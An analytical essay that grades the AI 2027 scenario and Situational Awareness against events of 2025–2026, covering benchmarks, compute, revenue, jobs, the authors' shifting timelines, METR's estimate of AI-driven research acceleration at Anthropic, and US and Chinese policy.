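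AI 2027 was more accurate about OSWorld, which tests how well AI can use ordinary computer programs. It predicted a score of 65% by August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% on 3 October. The comparison isn't exact, because the test's makers fixed bugs in it after AI 2027 was published. One older model scored eight points higher on the new version, and another scored seven points lower.

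The two results for time horizons come from the same data, compared with different curves. In 2025, AI kept up with a typical path from the authors' model, but not with the curve on a graph they had shared, which contained an error and rose faster that year. Keeping up with the model's path is harder in 2026, because it reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of the year.

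For compute, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had finished a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, though they were very unsure. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is half of what the story gives for Agent-0. The data centres themselves were closer to the story. The largest of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.4 million H100 chips, and each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a training run used 40% of that capacity for six months, it would total:

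1.4 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is very close to the story's 10²⁸, but companies also need their chips for experiments and customers.

### Why the average moves

The 65% figure depends on how the graders averaged the results. When they averaged by category, such as compute, they got between 58% and 66%. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace, so counting each prediction separately gives compute almost half the weight.

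The choice of average shifts the timeline by 11 months. At 58% of the scenario's pace, the equivalent of its January 2027 would arrive in April 2028, and at 84% it would arrive in May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the averages by category, which gave the 58% figure, the less favorable one for their forecast. Their reason was a good one, since they were less uncertain about how much compute companies would have than about what AI could do with it.

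They also judged most of the story's descriptions to be on pace. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and showed it booking a trip, but few people used it, much as in the story. The race was closer than they had expected, though, with the top American companies only zero to two months apart. A reader noted that customers were getting the best coding agents about a month after the companies had them, whereas in the story OpenBrain seemed to keep Agent-1 to itself for much longer. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

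A note added in July 2026 raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75% of the scenario's. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged.

Some of this rise is real. Revenue kept growing faster than in the scenario, and by spring investors valued the leading companies at close to $1 trillion, the scenario's figure for April 2026. But the set of graded predictions also changed. The August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out the computing budget of China's leading company, for lack of data, and graded uplift from public and internal models separately.

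Dropping old targets makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it means that the difference between the August figure and 65% doesn't show that progress accelerated. One remaining measure, public attention to AI, lowered the average even though it is a poor measure of technical progress. Lifland conceded that they perhaps should have left it out.

### Second Thoughts and the uplift score

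The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from test scores and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. It argued that the most important number was AI R&D uplift, which had scored only 17%, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this was harsher than it looked. They had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers. By the end of 2025, they thought uplift was about what they had originally estimated in April.

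Suppose, for example, that the scenario has AI speeding up research by 10% in April and 20% in December, but the true figures are 1% and 11%. The speed-up grows by ten percentage points in both cases. But a grader who compares the true December figure of 11% with the scenario's starting figure of 10% counts a gain of only one point out of ten, and scores the pace at 10%.

Second Thoughts corrected its review after these replies, but the starting error still matters because the speed of research depends on the level of uplift, not on how quickly uplift is rising. If uplift in December 2025 was at the level the scenario gave for April, reality was about eight months behind this part of the scenario.

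The estimates of uplift are also poor. Most come from people's own impressions, and METR's study showed that programmers can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. One reader pointed out that the speed-ups reported in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. By November, this measure looked very different. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from a METR estimate that AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

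### Can the authors grade themselves?

Kokotajlo and Lifland have their reputations at stake, and they graded some of the scenario's claims generously. For example, they counted its claim about biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. As a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected, the companies had done so only as a precaution.

On the other hand, they published every numerical prediction in a spreadsheet, reported the averages they didn't prefer, and gave themselves a very low score on uplift. These are good practices, though they don't replace an outside grader.

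The most thorough outside check is the *AI 2027 tracker*, by someone in Hamburg who helps organisations adopt AI and has no connection with the authors. AI agents gather evidence on 53 claims, and the tracker's author approves each change of status. In April 2026 the counts were:

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

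The first three rows add up to 27 claims, or 51% of the total. The share rises to 61% without the claims that nobody can test yet, and to 87% if "emerging" claims are also left out. Some of the claims marked "emerging" are probably misses. The tracker's author writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind, yet marks only four claims of any kind as behind.

The tracker is also less independent than it seems, because its author uses the AI Futures Project's grading as a reference point. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but he too relies on its authors, for the 70–90% figure. The best outside evidence is the raw data on revenue and test scores, which anyone can compare with the scenario.

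Another objection is that predicting 2025 in April 2025 isn't hard. Critics noted that few people had found the claims for that year radical, and that even a sceptic probably wouldn't have missed by much more. The authors deserve slightly more credit because they had finished a draft in December 2024. They also predicted revenue better than other forecasters did. The survey respondents who overestimated SWE-bench scores expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to be about half of what it was. Still, most of the claims about 2025 deserve only modest credit, and those about 2026 are a better test.

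A commenter on Second Thoughts made a deeper objection, that *AI 2027* combines two stories. In the scenario, AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027 and then suddenly takes over most office work, and the commenter argued that the first part can come true without the second. Second Thoughts likewise argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change don't disagree much about the years before AGI. Lifland replied that there would be plenty of evidence before AGI, though people would have to interpret it carefully.

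The commenter is right about most of the numbers, because someone who thinks AI will never automate research could also have expected revenue to triple and test scores to rise. The main exception is uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, because the scenario depends on that speedup being substantial during 2026.

### Coding in 2026

In the story's early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. In reality, coding agents improved very quickly that winter. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in April 2026 that progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than they expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The annualised revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had risen from $500 million in September 2025 to more than $2.5 billion.

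The 50% speed-up probably came later than in the scenario. In August Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast. AI research as a whole would have sped up less, because programming is only part of it and programmers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If companies passed 50% at all, it was most likely around the middle of the year.

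In AI 2027, Agent-1 knows more facts than any person and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it needs careful management and can't finish unfamiliar video games. This was a fair description of the best models in early 2026, although two of Anthropic's models had finished Pokémon games by June.

Time horizons fell far behind the path that had looked very accurate in February. Todd expects the 80% time horizon to be about six hours at the end of 2026, a twentieth of the 120 hours on that path. Closing the gap would take 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at Kokotajlo's April estimate of one doubling every four months.

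However, a single time horizon doesn't show how much AI's abilities vary between tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. AI may be ahead of the scenario on such tasks.

### Jobs for junior programmers

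In *AI 2027*, the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" by late 2026 because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. In early 2026, traders on a small play-money Manifold market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave the claim about the degree a 48% chance. That claim now looks right, at least for coursework, because AI that can prove new theorems and do a day's programming can handle an undergraduate's problem sets.

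The job market for young programmers did get worse. Haldar describes research by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 16% relative to the least exposed. Junior software engineers were among the worst affected. The 16% compares the two groups of occupations and isn't the share of jobs lost. For example, it would result if employment grew by 5% in the least exposed occupations and fell by 12% in the most exposed.

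Yet job postings for software engineers have risen since mid-2025. This rise and Brynjolfsson's finding can both be true if companies mostly want experienced people, which would fit the scenario, in which people who can manage teams of AIs earn a lot. Postings also reflect jobs that companies hope to fill, while Brynjolfsson counted people at work.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and the Stanford research institute SIEPR says only that AI may be part of the reason. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'* that Brynjolfsson still stood by his finding in June 2026. The scenario's claim about turmoil is right, and its explanation is probably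 partly right.

### The stock market and revenue

AI 2027 predicts that the stock market will rise 30% in 2026, which can't be checked until the end of December. In the scenario, companies that use AI well lead the rise, and there is no mention of AI pushing a whole industry's shares down. But by February, an index of software companies' shares had fallen 30% as investors worried that AI would replace those companies' products (Allwork.Space, 2026).

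AI companies' valuations rose quickly, but more slowly than in AI 2027, where the leading company is worth $3 trillion in December 2026. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November. On a logarithmic scale, that is 77% of the way from OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in April 2025 to the scenario's $3 trillion, which is close to the authors' overall estimate.

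AI 2027 most clearly underestimated revenue. It puts the leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, which Todd compares with about $65 billion for Anthropic. By July, Anthropic had already passed the $55 billion that the scenario gives for the end of the year.

The pace multiplier for 2026 is roughly 1.5, judging by the leading company's revenue. In AI 2027, that revenue triples during the year, from $18 billion to $55 billion. In reality, it quadrupled in ten months, from $20 billion (OpenAI) to $81 billion (Anthropic), which would have taken 15 months at the scenario's rate of growth.

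Kokotajlo considers revenue good evidence of AI's real abilities, because customers pay for what they find useful. Second Thoughts accepted that the figures were extraordinary but thought AI as capable as its test scores implied should be earning far more. Revenue also depends on prices, sales staff and how many chips a company can set aside for customers. It is strong evidence that AI is already useful at work, but weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to do research by itself.

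### Verdicts by kind of claim

| Kind | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025 | Too fast |
| Compute | New data centres can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP | Right |
| Capability | Personal-assistant agents are unreliable and little used in 2025 | Right |
| Capability | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Too fast |
| Capability | 65% on OSWorld by August 2025 | Too fast, by about a month |
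| Capability | The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Wrong |
| Capability | AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 | Too fast |
| Capability | AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches by late 2026 | Right |
| Capability | An 80% time horizon of three working weeks by the end of 2026 | Too fast |
| Capability | AI makes algorithmic progress three times as fast in January 2027 | Not yet due |
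| Capability | Superintelligence around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Economy | The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025 | Right |
| Economy | The leading company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | Too slow |
| Economy | The leading company is worth $3 trillion in December 2026 | Too fast |
| Economy | Turmoil in the job market for junior programmers in late 2026 | Right |
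| Economy | The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | Not yet due |

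## How AI 2027's authors changed their dates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues kept forecasting after they published *AI 2027*. Their dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and by November 2026 they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, much as in the scenario. They also changed which event they were forecasting. Four milestones matter here:

- Superhuman Coder: AI can do any coding job that an AI company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply.
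- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is a slightly easier milestone than the Superhuman Coder, and replaced it.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work. This is what the authors mean by AGI.

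| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Later than 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

### The first model and its critic

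The model that accompanied the scenario starts from METR's time horizon for coding tasks and extends it until AI can do the work of a Superhuman Coder. The simplest way is to assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed interval. METR originally estimated this interval at seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months for more recent models.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought each doubling might well come faster than the last. A person who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one, so later doublings might also be easier for an AI. They then factored in AI's help with AI research, which shortens the remaining doublings further.

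Small changes to these assumptions have large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, so the horizon would become infinite in just over four years, whatever its starting length. Growing from 15 minutes to a working month takes 9.4 doublings, or 31 months. If the starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, less than a second, AI would reach a working month only 12 months later. With a fixed five-month doubling time, the shorter starting horizon would add 50 months.

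The forum writer titotal focused on this in a long critique in June 2025. titotal argued that the accelerating curve had little justification, largely determined the answer, and fitted METR's results for older models poorly when extended backwards. titotal also pointed out that a graph the authors had shared widely didn't show the curve their model produced.

Lifland accepted that the graph was wrong and revised the model, but still thought the doublings would probably speed up. Because of the faulty graph, the grading of predictions for 2025 gave two figures for time horizons: 0.66 against the graphed curve and 1.04 against a corrected one.

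The critique weakened the model more than the scenario, because the scenario's date hadn't come from the model. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that work on the story began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, and mainly needed training on those. The timelines forecast came later and mostly explained the authors' reasoning. By then, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story. This defends the scenario against titotal's objections to the curve, but it also means the date rested on one person's judgement.

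### Three to five years later, then eighteen months earlier

On 31 December 2025 the group released a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, mainly because it assumed a smaller boost from AI in the years before full automation.

Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's output because Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. The old model's date for a Superhuman Coder was December 2028, while Lifland's median was 2030.

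The forecast moved by years because the authors rebuilt the model. Very little of the change came from events, since the time horizon had grown almost exactly as the corrected curve predicted. That is a good reason to put wide error bars on any date from such a model, including the later ones.

The next revision, in April 2026, relied more on evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's updated measurements and added three new AI models, which continued the faster trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

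A simple extrapolation shows how much each change was worth. Take an AI with a one-hour horizon, count 2,000 working hours in a year, and leave out any acceleration:

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Time to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Three years | 69 months |
| 5.5 months | One year | 60 months |
| 4 months | Three years | 50 months |
| 4 months | One year | 44 months |

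The faster doubling time, which METR's data supports, shifts the forecast about twice as much as the lower requirement, which is a judgement about how good a model seemed. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half. The authors also gave a little weight to repeated claims by researchers at AI companies that automated research was coming even sooner.

### Uplift and revenue as new inputs

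By August 2026 the authors had become unhappy with time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how fast the doublings will speed up. METR was also having trouble with its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

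The authors therefore added two other ways of estimating the date. The one they trusted most uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

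- The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings.
- 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, which gives May 2028.

This is easier to follow than the time-horizon model and has a clearer end point, but its starting point is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for current uplift, based on a METR experiment. Starting at 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to spring 2030.

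METR doesn't trust that experiment much either. In February METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and struggled to measure the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once.

The growth rate came largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those results imply a doubling time of two months. The authors lengthened it to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

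There were good reasons to be cautious about surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers from people about this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain would mean the AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood thought that very unlikely.

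The other new input was revenue. It had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The authors extended this relationship and guessed how much the leading company would earn by the time it had an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from calculations based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason, because he had chosen the uncertain numbers in each calculation. The authors say that, with one exception, they tried not to look at the results while choosing these numbers, but they admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

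### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Less than three months later, on 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which moved the forecasts more than anything in the August update had. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and drew on internal data and about fifteen interviews. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves.

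Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

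Readers can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

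METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said publicly that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the central estimate of the speedup in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

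### From twice as fast to 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's report. They used METR's figures to estimate a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling and the effects of the different causes multiply, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else contributes a factor of 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15.

They calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which would reach the same pace in April 2027. But the scenario's figures, 1.5-fold in early 2026 and 3-fold in January 2027, are for algorithmic progress alone, while METR estimated overall progress, which also depends on growth in compute. If algorithms and compute normally contribute equally, a 1.7-fold overall acceleration requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast as normal. The scenario passes that level by January 2027, so by this conversion the lead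 is two months at most. Either way, AI-driven acceleration had gone from one of the scenario's worst-scoring measures to one of its best.

The authors had not expected this speedup. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup for the year. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, wasn't surprised. People at the AI companies had been saying much the same for months, and Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier.

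Accelerating overall progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in each researcher's productivity. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Doubling the pace of overall progress without extra growth in compute requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour has to increase tenfold.

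That is close to the average twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But the figure came from emoji votes in Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

To get new dates, Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing what research to do, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
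| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| The August model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last date deserves the least trust because this method discards nearly all the simulations and keeps those with the most extreme settings. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave an acceleration of 1.7 less than a 4% chance. Also requiring a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later.

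Overall, they judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and that Top-Expert-Dominating AI had a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

### Objections to the new forecast

Nostalgebraist, who in 2020 had spotted the weak input in Cotra's model, offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about the same factor.

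Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly supports this. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR's own comparison also fits. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress.

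METR partly agrees with Nostalgebraist, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. They differ over what was keeping progress fast a year later, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material. One of the researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor. The 80% is therefore both the least checkable number in the argument and one of the most important:

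| Overall acceleration | AI's share | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.15 |

The last three rows are close to what Greenblatt had expected, and would give little reason to move the date to 2027.

Another possibility is that the larger Mythos models produced a one-off jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. If so, progress accelerated, but by less than METR's estimate for most of 2026. dprkay suspects that growth reached about twice the earlier rate only recently, and adds that the pattern could be noise.

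Mowshowitz answers that a jump alone might explain the public models but can't explain the unreleased ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who denies the acceleration, but it doesn't establish how large the acceleration is or what caused it. Anthropic's progress should stay on its new, steeper line if reasoning training was the cause, and the line should keep getting steeper if AI is. Results from a few more models should show which explanation is right.

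### How to score dates that keep moving

In some respects, there is a strong case that this was honest updating. The authors explained their revisions and published the probability that made their August model look bad. They also revised in both directions. If forecasters always revise the same way, readers can predict the next revision, which means the forecasters should already have made it. Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, so they don't obviously have that fault.

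But the evidence only loosely determines the dates. Rebuilding the forecasting model moved its output by three to five years while AI was progressing as the old version had predicted. Kokotajlo cut a key requirement by two thirds because of one impressive AI model. Then a single report, whose evidence is mostly secret, led to an earlier forecast, though three methods had seemed to confirm the previous one in August. Someone with different instincts could have used the same forecasting models to defend 2027 or the early 2030s.

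The forecasts can still be scored if graders fix the date of the forecast and the milestone in advance. Kokotajlo's April median for an Automated Coder and his August median for a Superhuman AI Researcher are separate forecasts, and a hit in 2027 for the November forecast wouldn't erase the earlier misses. A single median is also weak evidence of skill, since half of the events a good forecaster predicts should come later than the median. The November forecast assumed that neither governments nor companies would slow AI down substantially, so it won't count as a miss if either does.

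Shorter-range predictions are a better test. If AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November, a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. If the true figure was 1.3, the August model did well and the authors overreacted. METR's central estimate supports the higher figure, but Anthropic holds the evidence that could settle the question.

### Verdicts by kind of claim

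| Kind | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The time horizon follows the authors' widely shared graph in 2025 | Too fast |
| Capability | The time horizon follows the corrected curve in 2025 | Right |
| Capability | August 2026 model: AI is very unlikely to speed up progress 1.7-fold by November | Too slow, if METR's central estimate is right |
| Capability | Kokotajlo in April 2026: an Automated Coder by mid-2028 (median) | Not yet due |
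| Capability | Lifland in April 2026: an Automated Coder by mid-2030 (median) | Not yet due |
| Capability | All the authors in November 2026: a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Not yet due |
| Capability | All the authors in November 2026: a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | Not yet due |

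## Political and security predictions in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

The *AI 2027* authors' November forecast does not account for a deliberate slowdown, so it also depends on what governments and companies choose to do. Both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* predicted such choices, expecting Washington to draw AI companies into national defence, Beijing to begin a national push for AGI, and Chinese spies to steal American AI. Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", and Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote on the *AI 2027* website that their goal was "predictive accuracy". It is therefore fair to grade both as forecasts.

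### A government AGI project

Aschenbrenner's boldest political forecast, in the chapter *The Project*, is that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". In his account, the mood in Washington turns sombre "around 26/27", the leading AI companies "voluntarily" merge, and Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site to build AGI.

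The forecast's deadline hasn't passed, but the phrase "some form" makes it hard to prove wrong. Aschenbrenner wrote that the government didn't need to nationalise the companies, and that its relationship with them might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. On the loosest reading, large defence contracts would be enough to fulfil the forecast. The merger, the trillions and the secure site are a better test, and none of them had happened by December 2026.

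US policy mostly differed from these predictions, as *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* sets out. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to much of the world. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government got 25% of the revenue. The closest thing to the Project was the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 order that invoked the Manhattan Project. It put the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI for science but left the AI companies alone. A congressional advisory commission had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), but Congress hasn't funded one.

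In August 2026 a grader could reasonably say that export controls had loosened, but they have since tightened again. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China. It had also halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, after new US rules meant to keep Chinese companies from using chips in other countries' data centres (AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026).

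Aschenbrenner expected the government to respond late to AI. In early March 2020, he recalled, almost nobody took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The response to the atomic bomb took longer. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941. If AI follows either pattern, government inaction in 2026 would be weak evidence about what the government will do by 2028.

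This argument is reasonable, but it means that hardly anything before the deadline could count against the forecast. It also assumes that officials will recognise the emergency. Some of the events that Aschenbrenner thought would alarm Washington have already happened without leading to a Project. AI has outdone people with PhDs at mathematics, and a Chinese state-sponsored group has used Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign.

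*AI 2027* describes a more modest role for the government. In late 2026, the Defense Department "quietly begins contracting OpenBrain directly for cyber, data analysis, and R&D". The real department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had named the type of contract OpenAI got, though they weren't at all confident about it.

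In AI 2027, the White House becomes seriously concerned in February 2027, when officials see how well Agent-2 can hack. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President takes the advice of technology executives and only adds security requirements to its contract. These events aren't due yet. The contract arrangement is closer to current policy than the merger Aschenbrenner predicts, because the government buys from the companies without running them.

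### The first slowdown

Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both predicted that restraint would come mainly from the government. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thought competition could push the companies to "simply race through the intelligence explosion". In AI 2027, the security staff at OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company, mostly can't adopt measures that would slow research.

The first announced slowdown came from Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and no government had publicly asked for it.

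The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the step would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that a company that gives up so little hasn't shown it can resist competition, but a grader should still record that a company moved first.

### China wakes up

The mid-2026 chapter of *AI 2027* is called "China Wakes Up". China's leader, who has long distrusted software companies, "finally commits fully to the big AI push he had previously tried to avoid". AI companies begin to share their research, and over the next year their best people join a single group led by a fictional company, DeepCent. Most new chips go to one enormous data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

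| In the story, mid-2026 | In reality |
|---|---|
| The state starts to merge China's AI research | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Most new chips go to a single site, which has 2 million H100-equivalents by February 2027 | One of China's largest data centres has about 100,000 |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Probably about right |
| Chinese chips are about three years behind | Huawei's are about two generations behind |
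| DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain | Four months on one measure, probably more in practice |

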